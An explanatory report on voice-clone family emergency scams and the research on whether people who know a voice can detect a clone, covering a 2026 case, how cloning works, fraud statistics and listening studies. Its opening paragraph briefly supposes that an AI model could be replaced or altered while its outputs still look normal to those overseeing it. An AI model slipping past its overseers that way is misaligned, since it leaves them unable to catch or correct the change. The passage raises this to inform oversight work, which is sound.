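# Why people who know someone well miss an impersonation, and what that implies for AI oversight

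## Voice-cloning scams and how detection is measured

A family emergency scam is a fraud in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, or claims to speak for one, and asks for money at once. It is usually called a grandparent scam when the target is a grandparent. Some callers now use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Their targets have often known the imitated voice for decades, yet some still pay, which raises the question of how well knowing a voice protects against an imitation. People who oversee AI systems face a similar question. Someone who knows a model well, and judges from its outputs whether it is behaving acceptably, might not notice that it has been replaced or changed if the outputs still look as expected.

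### A call in May 2026

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from a number with no name attached at 10:22 on the morning of May 14, 2026. A man said he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks, Del Mastro wrote in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her testimony to the US Senate's aging committee. He then put a voice on the line, and Del Mastro heard crying, panic and an apology to "Mom". "IT WAS HER VOICE", she wrote. She told Good Morning America that she heard sobbing and a struggle to breathe. The man then told a story about cocaine in his trunk, a drug deal the daughter had seen and a cartel boss, and said he wanted $20,000.

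Arshad (2026) describes how the call unfolded in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The man told Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and ordered her to get dressed and leave the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. He then named a grocery store where he said he would release her daughter. Del Mastro went there, found nobody, and called her daughter, who had been at work the entire time.

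Del Mastro recognized the voice almost at once. From here on, "recognition" means judging whom or what something resembles, and "authentication" means establishing that it really comes from the claimed source. She may well have been right that the voice resembled her daughter's very closely. Authentication came five hours later, when she dialed her daughter's number.

It is also uncertain whether software produced the voice. Good Morning America treated the use of AI as a suspicion, while Arshad's headline presented it as fact. A short burst of sobbing, from a caller who had just mentioned panic attacks, could have come from a clone or from an accomplice in the same room. The victim can't easily tell which, and nearly all the evidence about such calls has the same uncertainty.

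### How a clone is made

Voice cloning builds on ordinary text-to-speech, which works in three steps, as Sun, Yang and Lyu explain in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). A front end converts written text into phonemes, the basic sound units of a language. An acoustic model converts the phonemes into a description of how the sound should change over time. A vocoder then turns that description into an audible waveform.

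A cloning system adds a speaker encoder, which reduces a recording of the target to a list of numbers representing how that person sounds. The acoustic model then uses those numbers to generate speech in that voice from whatever sentence the user types. The recording can be short because the model has already learned how speech sounds in general from large collections of recordings, and needs only what is particular to the target. Systems of the 1990s joined recorded fragments of speech, so an engineer had to record and maintain a new database for each added voice.

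A related method, voice conversion, starts from speech instead of text. The software keeps a source speaker's words and intonation but changes the voice to that of the person being impersonated, so a scammer can act out what they want that person to say.

Current systems need a few seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice, according to Sun and colleagues. Arshad cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds were enough for a clone with an "85% match" to the original. McAfee sells protection against such scams, and a match score doesn't measure how often a clone fools a relative. It is no longer disputed, though, that a short sample is enough, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, warns that a scammer can take the clip from anything the relative has posted online. The tools are also easy to get. Arshad reports that Consumer Reports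 examined six cloning products in March 2025, and four of them let its researchers clone a voice from public audio after they ticked a box saying they had the right to do so.

Voice clones have weaknesses that a relative might be well placed to notice. According to Sun and colleagues, models trained to minimize their average error drift toward the average speaker, so the output can sound convincingly human but lose what is peculiar to one person. Accents slip on rare words, and few systems control in detail how creaky or breathy a voice is or how the speaker draws out the end of a phrase. A stranger can't tell that these traits are missing, but a parent might, given a good line and a calm minute to listen.

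### The scam before cloning

This kind of fraud doesn't require voice cloning. Montgomery County's police page *Family member kidnapped or in distress scam* cites an FBI warning from April 2012 headed "The Grandparent Scam: Don't Let It Happen to You". Four years later, Google's WaveNet showed that a neural network could generate highly realistic speech. The earlier cloned-voice frauds that Sun and colleagues mention include one from 2019, in which a British energy company lost $243,000 to an imitation of its parent company's chief executive.

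Before voice cloning, callers had to use their own voices. Emily Wu, an attorney at the FTC, says they speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different, and sometimes pass the phone to a second scammer who plays a lawyer. An older FTC handout on "grandkid" scams attributes the persuasive details to social networks and hacked email accounts, and does not mention synthetic speech. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists cloning as one tactic alongside the fake police officer and the fake doctor. According to the summary in CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the newest alert, from November 2026, adds faked video, but the caller still asks for money for bail or car repairs and still wants secrecy and a fast payment.

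For years before voice cloning, grandparents mistook a soft-spoken stranger for a grandson often enough to keep the fraud going. If people paid callers who did not sound much like the relative, a payment after a cloned call is only weak evidence that the clone was good or that the victim knew the voice poorly. The victim may never have used that knowledge, or may have had a doubt and overruled it under the pressure of the script. AARP, the American organization for older people, calls cloning "a new wrinkle" and says that AI makes the scam more effective. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing cloned and uncloned calls, which the official statistics do not allow.

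### What the official figures count

News reports on these scams rely on two FBI numbers: more than 22,000 complaints that mention AI, which Huffman (2026) repeats in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, and $352 million in AI-related losses among people over 60. Both numbers are correct, but they cover different age groups. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, people of all ages filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of those complaints and reported $352 million of the losses.

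That comes to about $112,000 per older complainant, which does not look like bail money. Most of it probably isn't. Across all ages, investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI files grandparent scams under "Confidence/Romance", together with fake lovers, and in that whole category 626 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million. For "distress" scams, its term for calls that imitate a loved one in trouble, the bureau gives a figure of just over $5 million. (The breakdown by crime type is incomplete. Its rows add up to roughly 13,500 complaints, well short of 22,364, so the 626 may be too low.)

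The FTC, which keeps a separate count, reported in June 2026 that Americans had lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, close to three times the 2020 figure, and that nearly one in three fraud reports concerned an imposter. Scammers posing as businesses or government agencies took more than half of that money. The agency gave no separate total for scammers posing as relatives. In its 2023 data, people aged 60 and over were 53% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to someone posing as a friend or family member. A Gallup survey that Arshad cites found no difference by age, but it asked about scams of every kind.

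None of these figures shows how many calls used a clone. The FBI's "AI Related" label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It can include calls in which an accomplice did the voice but the victim later read about cloning and suspected AI, and it can miss cloned calls that the victim never suspected. Nobody knows how large either error is. Gallup's estimate that 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake also rests on victims' impressions. The FBI did not record the label for the older group in 2023 or 2024, so there is no way to establish a trend for them.

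Scams are also under-reported. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* says reported losses are a fraction of the real ones. Failed scam calls are even harder to count. About four in five of the roughly one million people who reported an imposter scam in 2025 had lost nothing (Quartz, 2026), so at least some people who see through a caller report it. But nobody knows how many just hang up, and without that number we can't calculate a success rate for scam calls, with or without a cloned voice.

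### Sensitivity and response bias

Even a complete register of frauds would leave out half of what is needed to measure how well people detect cloned voices, because it would not include false alarms. If the task is to detect fakes, a mother who hangs up on a clone of her daughter's voice scores a hit, and a mother who believes the clone scores a miss. A false alarm occurs when she hangs up on her real daughter, who is in real trouble. No fraud agency collects those cases, but they are needed to judge a listener's skill, since she could avoid every miss by hanging up on everyone without being a good judge of voices.

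Psychologists separate the two things with a pair of measures from signal detection theory. Suppose that each voice leaves the listener with some impression of fakeness, strong or weak. Real voices scatter around one level and fakes around a higher one, and the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d-prime, is the distance between the centers of the curves in units of their spread:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

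Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d-prime of zero means that the listener cannot tell real from fake at all. Response bias is the listener's leaning toward one answer whatever the evidence, and a common measure of it is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where zero means no leaning, a negative value a readiness to answer "fake", and a positive value a readiness to answer "real". Imagine one listener who catches 84% of fakes but also rejects half of all real voices, and another who catches only half the fakes but rejects just 16% of real voices. Both have a d-prime of 1. They hear equally well, and differ only in how much suspicion it takes before they act on it.

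*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test so far, with 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. In each round, a player heard one clip, could replay it freely, judged it real or fake, and then saw the right answer. The fakes came from 138 speech systems, and the software was more likely to play fakes that had fooled people than easy ones. Müller ran the same game in 2021 with 472 players and 13 systems.

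| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips called fake (hit rate) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called fake (false-alarm rate) | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Response bias (c) | about 0 | −0.10 |

The first two rows give Müller and Choong's accuracy scores. Players were right about real speech 72.7% of the time in 2021 and 64.1% in 2026. The last two rows are this report's own calculations from those percentages, pooled over all players.

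The players of 2026 appear to have been worse than those of 2021 at telling real clips from fakes, although Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the traces of synthesis and have simply grown more distrustful of everything. Distrust alone would have raised both the share of real clips rejected and the share of fakes caught. If the 2026 players had kept the sensitivity of 2021 and become suspicious enough to reject 35.9% of real clips, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. The score on fakes stayed steady because extra suspicion roughly cancelled out the loss of sensitivity.

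It is unclear how much of that loss is due to the listeners, because the clips changed between the two studies. The later fakes include many from commercial services and from systems built like large language models. Players caught only 61.3% of the commercial fakes and 65.9% of those from the language-model-like systems, while scores for older designs were above 75%. With the same false-alarm rate, the commercial figure gives a d-prime of about 0.65, and commercial services are the easiest for a scammer with a credit card to use. The real clips also changed. They came from three collections, at least one of them newer than the first study. Most of the fall in d-prime comes from errors on real clips, some of which may simply sound odd.

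Half the clips were real by design, but the overall accuracy of 68.7% is closer to the accuracy on fakes than it would be with an even split. Working backward from these scores suggests that about 65% of the judgments were of fakes. If so, players who saw the answer after every clip had good reason to lean toward "fake", and that lean is weak evidence of how much they would distrust a voice on the telephone.

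The game also differs from the scam call in Martinez because its players were looking for fakes and nobody was threatening their children. Players received feedback, which they wouldn't get on a phone call, and accuracy rose from 67.0% in a player's first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. Müller and Choong asked players about their age, their computer skills and whether English was their native language, but not whether they had ever heard the speaker before.

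## What it means to know a voice

The players in Müller and Choong's game were judging people they had probably never met. A parent on the telephone is familiar with the voice, meaning they know it from past exposure. This familiarity can be intimate (family, a partner, a close friend), acquainted (a colleague, a teacher) or public (a celebrity). How well familiarity protects against an imitation depends on what someone who "knows" a voice can do.

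### Four abilities

People use "knowing a voice" to mean four different abilities. A listener can tell whether the same person spoke in two clips without knowing who it was. A listener can also find a voice familiar but fail to place it, which happens more often with voices than with faces. The third ability is naming the speaker, and the fourth is authenticating the voice, which Del Mastro did only when she called her daughter. The first three draw on the sound and on memory. Authentication also depends on what else could have produced the same sound, which a listener can't determine from the sound alone.

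Some evidence that recognizing familiar voices and telling strangers' voices apart are separate abilities comes from people with phonagnosia, an impairment in processing a speaker's identity. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) reviews studies in which some patients with brain injuries could tell strangers' voices apart but could not recognize familiar ones, while others showed the reverse. If the two abilities are separate, recognizing a mother's voice is not just a practiced version of comparing two clips. But Lavan and McGettigan caution that the studies used comparison tasks for strangers' voices and recognition tasks for familiar ones, so the difference in tasks may partly explain the results.

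In *The processing of intimately familiar and unfamiliar voices*, Plante-Hébert, Boucher and Jemel (2021) recorded the brain's electrical activity to try to separate the sense of familiarity from knowing who is speaking. They call only the first "recognition" and the second "identification". Here, "recognition" covers both. Thirteen listeners heard 12 men speaking Quebec French, and each listener knew exactly one of the men intimately. The men had similar average pitch (within one semitone) and no noticeable regional accent, and all spoke the same eight four-syllable phrases. A third of the trials used the familiar man's voice. Another third used one stranger's voice, so that the researchers could distinguish the effects of long acquaintance from those of repetition during the session. The rest were divided among the other strangers.

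The response to the familiar man differed from the response to strangers at two points, 200 to 250 milliseconds after the phrase began and roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds after. The stranger whose voice was repeated often produced neither difference. His voice did stand out from the rarely heard ones at 300 to 350 milliseconds, but only in the second half of the session, when listeners had come to know the voice but not whose it was. Plante-Hébert and colleagues interpret the early difference as recognition of the voice and the late one as retrieval of who the man is. The evidence for the early difference is weaker, because it rests on comparisons with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04 in 13 people. If that difference is real, the brain begins to treat an intimate voice differently after about one syllable, and Del Mastro's near-instant recognition was not unusual.

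In separate blocks, the listeners pressed a key to say whether each voice was the familiar one. They accepted the familiar man 98.2% of the time and wrongly accepted a stranger 0.35% of the time. That gives a d-prime of about 4.8 for detecting the familiar voice, compared with 0.92 for the players of 2026. The researchers dropped the slowest 22% of responses, which may have raised the score. The two scores also measure different tasks, since none of the strangers was trying to sound like the listener's friend.

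A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the source is real than if it is fake. In this experiment, the answer "that's him" was about 280 times more probable when the familiar man was speaking than when a stranger was (98.18% divided by 0.35%). If the only alternative to a friend is a random stranger, recognition works very well as authentication. But suppose a clone draws the same answer 80% of the time (an invented figure). The ratio falls to about 1.2, so "that's him" is hardly evidence, even though the listener's hearing and memory haven't changed.

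For a long time, a voice mistaken for someone else's almost always belonged to a random stranger, not an imitator. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged (2003) wrote in *The Law is Not Science* that in more than 100 forensic voice comparisons he had never met a criminal who put an innocent person at risk by imitating their voice. Nor had any suspect claimed to be the victim of an imitator. People who treated recognizing a voice as proof of identity were therefore seldom harmed by it.

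### How memory stores a familiar voice

One person's voice varies a great deal. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) lists colds, stress, lack of sleep, crying, aging and the choice of audience among the causes. A listener therefore has to "tell people together", recognizing one speaker across different sounds, as well as tell them apart. Strangers often mistake variation within a voice for a change of speaker, and listeners who know the voice make this mistake less often. In one experiment the paper describes, listeners sorted 30 short clips from a television show by speaker. The clips came from two speakers, but people who had never seen the show heard between four and nine, and people who knew it heard three or four.

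According to one influential theory, by the voice researchers Jody Kreiman and Diana Sidtis, people compare strangers' voices one feature at a time, by pitch, speed and quality, but hear a familiar voice as a whole pattern.

*Understanding the mechanisms of familiar voice-identity recognition in the human brain* (Maguinness, Roswandowitz and von Kriegstein, 2018) gives a more mechanical account, which builds on earlier prototype models. The listener carries a prototype, an average of all the voices they have heard. When someone speaks, the listener picks out the features that differ from this prototype and compares them with stored reference patterns, one for each known person. If the distance from a pattern is below a threshold, the listener accepts the voice as that person's. A new voice fits no stored pattern at first, but repeated exposure creates one.

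If a voice's identity lies in how it differs from the average, people with unusual voices should be easier to recognize. Rosenhouse, Lavner and Gath (1995), in *On the Identification of Familiar Voices*, proposed this after recording 20 men from an Israeli kibbutz and asking fellow members who was saying "good morning". Accuracy varied more by speaker than by listener: individual listeners got between 45% and 85% right, while the rates for individual speakers ran from 11% to 100%. On this model, the drift of cloning systems toward the average speaker could help listeners detect a clone.

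People may store familiar voices as averages. In *Familiarity and Voice Representation*, Fontaine, Love and Latinus (2017) found that listeners identified a celebrity better from a blend of many recordings of that person's voice. Blending did not help with voices that listeners had just learned in the laboratory.

Knowing a voice must involve more than storing an average, however. In *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 26 people while playing them clips of a friend or partner, of a voice they had learned in training and of a new voice. Clips of the friend or partner produced the least similar patterns of brain activity, even after a correction for acoustic differences. The researchers had expected these patterns to be the most similar, as they should be if memory reduces a person to one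 fixed pattern. Yet listeners recognized the friend or partner 98.9% of the time, against 87.6% for the trained voice.

Kanber and colleagues suggest that people remember how a familiar person's voice varies, in addition to any abstract pattern. The scan can't show what information the brain activity carried, and part of the effect could come from listeners reading more into a friend's words and mood. If they are right, though, relatives have more ways to detect a voice clone, because they can check whether it varies as the person's voice does as well as whether it is close enough to the person's average.

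### How little speech is enough

People can recognize an intimate voice from very few syllables. In an earlier study, Plante-Hébert tested 44 people aged 18 to 65 with voice line-ups. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that they almost always identified very familiar voices once the speaker had said four syllables, such as "merci beaucoup", but failed on shorter utterances however well they knew the speaker. In their later paper, Plante-Hébert and colleagues instead reported that people can identify an intimate voice from a single syllable, but much less reliably.

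People can recognize their partner's voice from a filler sound alone. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, recorded 16 couples in conversation and extracted "um" and "mm" sounds that lasted 0.6 seconds on average. Each participant judged whether a sound came from their partner, from a voice they had learned a few minutes earlier or from a third person. They were right 91.3% of the time about their partner and 64.4% of the time about the newly learned voice. A control group who learned the partners' voices from scratch were right about them only 62.7% of the time, so the advantage came from years of listening and not from the voices being distinctive.

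This is strong evidence that familiarity helps, but the participants chose among three named people and knew that the partner was one of them. Scores drop when there are more candidates. The kibbutz members, who chose from a list of 28 names, identified 60% of speakers from "good morning" and 29% from isolated vowels. When they failed, they nearly always said that they could not identify the speaker, and they mistook one man for another only three times. All the speakers belonged to the kibbutz, so the test could not show how readily a member would accept an outsider's voice as a fellow member's.

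*Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network* (Foulkes and Barron, 2000) did include outsiders. Ten male university friends, who had lived together for two years, and two men from outside the group each left a scripted message on an answering machine from a mobile phone. The friends listened to extracts of eight to ten seconds. They sometimes mistook each outsider for one of their own, although neither outsider was imitating anyone, and one friend failed to recognize himself. Men with strong accents or unusual pitch were the easiest to identify, and men of average pitch were harder. Of all these experiments, this one is the most like a scam call, because the voices came over a phone line and could belong to a stranger.

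Other failures occur when the voice itself changes. Lavan and colleagues cite a study in which listeners scored close to chance at recognizing people they knew who spoke in falsetto, even with 15 seconds of speech. Whispering and deliberate disguise also lower accuracy, although accuracy for whispered voices stays above chance.

Peter Ladefoged later described failing to tell his own voice from his father's. He had recorded a conversation with his parents, and even after careful analysis he could not say whether he or his father had made a given remark. Expert training and a lifetime of exposure did not help him, because the two voices were almost identical. This is better evidence than the most quoted failure, in which he is said to have missed his own mother's voice in a listening experiment. That story is second-hand and should carry little weight. *The Ability of Listeners to Identify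 Voices* (Ladefoged and Ladefoged, 1980) did test one man on 52 voices, 29 of them belonging to people he knew, with samples of three lengths, but its abstract does not mention his mother.

People may also misjudge their own skill at recognizing voices. *Normal recognition of famous voices in developmental prosopagnosia* cites a test of 730 people in which self-rated ability correlated only weakly (0.14) with scores on celebrity voices. Only two of the 20 worst performers rated themselves below average. The test doesn't show whether people are equally mistaken about how well they know their own children's voices.

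### What a familiar listener forgives

A mother has to recognize her daughter's voice even when the daughter has a cold, is crying or is calling over a bad line, because the daughter may need her most when she doesn't sound normal. In the threshold model, this means a generous Th, or a response bias toward answering "real". This bias helps a voice clone pass, since the mother can mistake a flaw in the synthesis for distress or a poor connection.

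A second task in the study by Kanber and colleagues provides evidence against the simplest version of this argument. They altered their couples' recorded sentences in steps, shifting the pitch and the apparent length of the vocal tract, the passage above the vocal cords that gives a voice its resonance. They had no firm prediction, because someone who knows a voice well might accept larger changes to it, or might accept fewer, having a better idea of what the person can sound like. Recognition of the partner fell with every step in either direction, from 98.9% for the unaltered voice to 58.6% at worst. Recognition of the newly learned voice fell much less, partly because it started lower. In a similar experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Familiar Voices are Easier to Understand, Even if We Don’t Recognize Them*, people also recognized their partners less well from altered recordings.

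Partners' tolerance seems to follow the range of sounds that the person really makes, and a longer or shorter vocal tract produces sounds outside that range. This gives partners some protection against a crude imitation but less against a good clone, because the software is designed to reproduce the pitch and resonance they expect.

Tolerance of this kind also depends on having heard the person's full vocal range. Lavan and colleagues report that students who knew their lecturers' voices were better than strangers at matching the lecturers' laughter to their speech, but were far from perfect, probably because they had seldom heard those lecturers laugh. Few parents have often heard a grown daughter in terror. When a caller plays ten seconds of sobbing, even a parent has little to compare it with, and almost any oddity has an innocent explanation. Tests with clones of known speakers are needed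 to measure how much a clone gains from this.

### Recognized and still rejected

Accepting that someone is the person you know appears to take more than a close enough match. People with Capgras syndrome believe that someone close to them, often a partner or relative, has been replaced by an identical or nearly identical impostor. The review *Beyond the Imposter* (2025) describes how this belief persists even though they recognize the person's physical and behavioral traits. The syndrome is rare and occurs with psychiatric illness and with neurological damage.

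*Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (2019) outlines the most influential explanation, which holds that people recognize a face by two routes, one conscious and one emotional. Some patients with prosopagnosia, who cannot consciously recognize faces, still show a change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, when they see a familiar one. Patients with Capgras syndrome consciously recognize the face, but their usual bodily response is weak. They explain the missing feeling by concluding that the person must be someone else.

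On this account, the conviction that "it's really her" rests partly on a feeling that comes with recognition. That feeling can't verify where a face or voice came from. Capgras patients lack it and reject the real person, while a frightened parent may feel it fully and accept a clone. The explanation assumes that conscious recognition is intact in these patients, which Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues (2014) doubted enough to test in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*.

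*Auditory Delusional Misidentification* (Shaw, Durrant and colleagues, 2024) describes Mrs W, a 70-year-old inpatient with a first episode of psychosis who could speak to her husband only by phone during the COVID-19 pandemic. She became certain that the man on the line was an impostor, though she recognized her husband at once when staff showed her a photograph of him. Her reasons for rejecting the voice were "a different tone" and "different words". It isn't clear whether the voice sounded different to her or whether she found these reasons after she was already convinced. The delusion cleared with medication, and she recognized her husband when she met him again after leaving the hospital.

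## Whether people who know the speaker detect a clone

Someone who knows a voice might hear mistakes in a clone that a stranger would miss. To measure that advantage, researchers need to play the same clones to people who know the speaker and to people who don't. They also need to play real recordings to both groups, so that they can count false alarms. Hardly any study has done all of this, and most have used famous speakers, for whom it is easy to find listeners who know the voice.

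### Strangers

Strangers usually mistake a good clone for the person it copies. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 220 American speakers from their responses to two prompts. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real and from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median was 83%. For two different people with similar voices, it was 11%. The median listener was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "same" when the second clip was real as when it was cloned.

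Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.7. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

Listeners in a British experiment showed almost no ability to tell voice clones from real voices. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 50 people 40 real voices and an ElevenLabs clone of each, made from about four minutes of speech. The listeners called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Their average sensitivity (d-prime) was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Another 50 people averaged 0.13 on a similar test. Both groups leaned toward answering "human". Synthetic voices with no human original were much easier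 to spot, and listeners in a parallel experiment called only 41% of them human.

The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip, real or cloned, and had regenerated any clone that had obvious faults. These steps suit a test of how real a cloned voice can sound at its best, but they also remove cues that a familiar listener might use. The couples that Kanber and colleagues tested could recognize each other from an "um".

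*VIPBench* (2026), by Tang and Groh, is the largest and newest study of whether clones sound like their originals. It collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, using clones from another commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. That is lower than the figure from Barrington and colleagues, but listeners also accepted two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time. In both studies, listeners accepted a clone more than 80% as often as a second real recording.

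Tang and Groh also collected data that could show whether familiarity with a speaker helps listeners detect a clone. On every trial, listeners tried to pick the first speaker's name from a list of four, or answered "I don't know". They picked the right name in about 22% of trials, though some of these were presumably lucky guesses. Tang and Groh don't report whether the listeners who named the speaker correctly accepted fewer clones than the others did, but the comparison could be made from their public data, which include every individual answer. Based on the published proportions, about 800 judgments of a clone against its original should come from people who had named the speaker correctly.

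### Famous voices

The result most favorable to familiarity comes from *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 200 Americans. Participants listened to pairs of clips and said whether both came from the same person. SV2TTS, a publicly available system, generated the fakes from 30 seconds of each speaker's voice. The famous speakers were Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, and over 90% of participants said they had heard them before. The unfamiliar speakers came from VCTK, a research collection of people reading sentences aloud. Another four speakers were strangers whom participants heard for 30 seconds to two minutes beforehand.

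| Answer to "same person?" | Unfamiliar | Heard briefly | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker: yes | 90.9% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Two real clips of one speaker: no | 0% | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| Real clip and fake: yes | 17.3% | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| Real clip and fake: no | 50.0% | 50.3% | 79.9% |

(The remaining answers were "not sure".)

Participants rejected 79.9% of the fakes of famous speakers and 50.0% of the fakes of strangers. These two numbers cover only the fakes, though later papers tend to cite them as people's accuracy at telling real voices from artificial ones. Participants also accepted fewer of the real recordings of famous people, 76.4% compared with 90.9% for strangers. If any answer short of "yes" counts as a rejection, d-prime is about 2.5 for the famous voices and 2.3 for the unfamiliar ones. Most of the 30-point gap in rejected fakes therefore looks like response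 bias, with listeners holding famous voices to a stricter standard, rather than a better ability to tell real from fake.

A stricter standard is still useful in practice, though it causes more false alarms. Listeners were about 19 times more likely to say "yes" to a famous voice when both clips were real than when one was fake, compared with about five times for a stranger's voice.

Participants rejected real pairs of voices they knew, which is odd because familiar listeners are normally better at hearing that two different-sounding clips come from one person. The recordings may explain this. Sentences read aloud for a research collection probably sound alike from clip to clip, while two clips of a politician may differ in room, microphone and mood. If so, the survey's results reflect the type of recording as much as the listener's familiarity with the voice. The survey also used only two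 famous people.

The clones were also poor by current standards. The same team thought its fake voice was so weak that in most of its staged interviews it told participants the speaker was unwell. Still, none of the 14 interviewees, who were not listening for a fake, showed any suspicion during the call.

With better clones, knowing a celebrity's voice helped much less. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested 28 native Spanish speakers with ElevenLabs clones. Part of the test used ten Spanish celebrities, each heard once in a real interview clip and once as a clone saying the same words. Listeners judged each clip natural or artificial and said whether they knew the celebrity's voice. They were right about 76.7% of the clips when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

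The team predicted that knowing the speaker would help listeners detect a clone, but concluded that it doesn't substantially help. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the comparison rests on at most 560 answers. Even if half of those concerned known voices and every answer were independent, the margin of error would run from about four points worse on known voices to ten points better. The actual margin is wider because the same 28 people each gave several answers.

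The survey by Wenger and colleagues falls within that range when both studies use the same measure. Averaged over real and fake pairs, its participants' accuracy was about 78% for famous speakers and 70% for unfamiliar ones, so the advantage was about eight points, not 30.

Another difficulty with the Spanish result is that listeners reported whether they knew a voice after hearing the clip. Someone who heard a bad clone of a favorite singer might not have recognized the singer, and the researchers would then have counted the voice as unfamiliar. The study's best evidence that some kind of knowledge helps concerns language. The same listeners were right about 74.5% of the Spanish interview clips but only 57.7% of the Japanese ones, and all but four of them knew no Japanese.

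In one study, people were worse at detecting clones of a better-known voice. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, described the study in an article for CREST, a British center for research on security threats. The 120 participants correctly identified AI-generated samples about 73% of the time when the apparent speaker was Linus Sebastian, a celebrity with a smaller following, but 63% of the time when it was Donald Trump. McVean suggests that a known voice reminds listeners of what they know and feel about the person, which can distract them from how the voice sounds. For example, one participant thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump.

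That explanation is plausible, and it would apply to families too, since a parent can judge by far more than the sound of a voice. But the Trump clone may have been better than the Sebastian clone, and a comparison of two people can't rule that out. The article calls the findings preliminary and gives no score for real recordings, so readers can't tell whether participants were worse at distinguishing Trump's real voice from the clone or just more willing to believe any recording of him was real.

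Some followers of online celebrities notice differences between a cloned voice and the original. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had 65 people watch an animated character that spoke with the cloned voice of a content creator they followed. Each had to give the creator's real name and stage name and to have watched something by the creator in the past three months. In their written comments, participants often said that they recognized the voice and then described how it differed from the original. Nobody had asked them to detect anything, and an animated character is an obvious hint that something is artificial. But the comments show that open-source clones in 2026 could still differ from the original voice in ways that a fan could describe.

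The celebrity studies leave open whether knowing a voice helps people detect a clone. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit, and perhaps a small disadvantage that depends on what people think of the celebrity. They do rule out anything close to reliable protection, because even listeners who knew the voice and were looking for fakes made mistakes in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

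### A short introduction to a voice

Hearing someone speak for a minute or two does not seem to help people detect a clone of their voice. In the survey by Wenger and colleagues, participants rejected 50.3% of the fakes of people they had briefly heard and 50.0% of the fakes of strangers. They accepted fewer of the real pairs for the briefly heard speakers, so d-prime, calculated as before, was about 1.4 for those speakers and 2.3 for strangers. The briefly heard group had four speakers, so the lower score may have more to do with their particular voices than with the brief exposure.

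Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, played 30 volunteers about 15 seconds of each of four newsreaders from NBC and the BBC before testing them. The researchers made the clones with an open-source system trained on at least an hour of each newsreader's speech, then cleaned them up by hand. Participants correctly identified 70% of the real clips and 63% of the clones, a d-prime of about 0.86. The game players of 2026, who had no introduction to the voices, scored a similar 0.92, though the clips and systems differed too much for a direct comparison. Some participants said they had compared a clip with the voice they remembered.

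Listeners' brains may register differences between voices that the listeners can't use to spot a fake. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to the acoustic differences between real and AI-generated voices, but the listeners became no better at telling them apart. This is weak evidence about whether people can detect a clone of a voice they have heard for 20 years.

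### A professor's students and colleagues

The evidence on voices that people know from work or study comes from one experiment. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned the voice of a professor at Offenburg University of Applied Sciences using Tacotron 2, a design Google published in 2018. They trained it on about three hours of his speech, half from online lectures on Zoom and half from a professional recording. In an online survey, 102 people heard ten real clips and eleven fakes and rated each as real, rather real, rather fake or fake, or answered "no idea".

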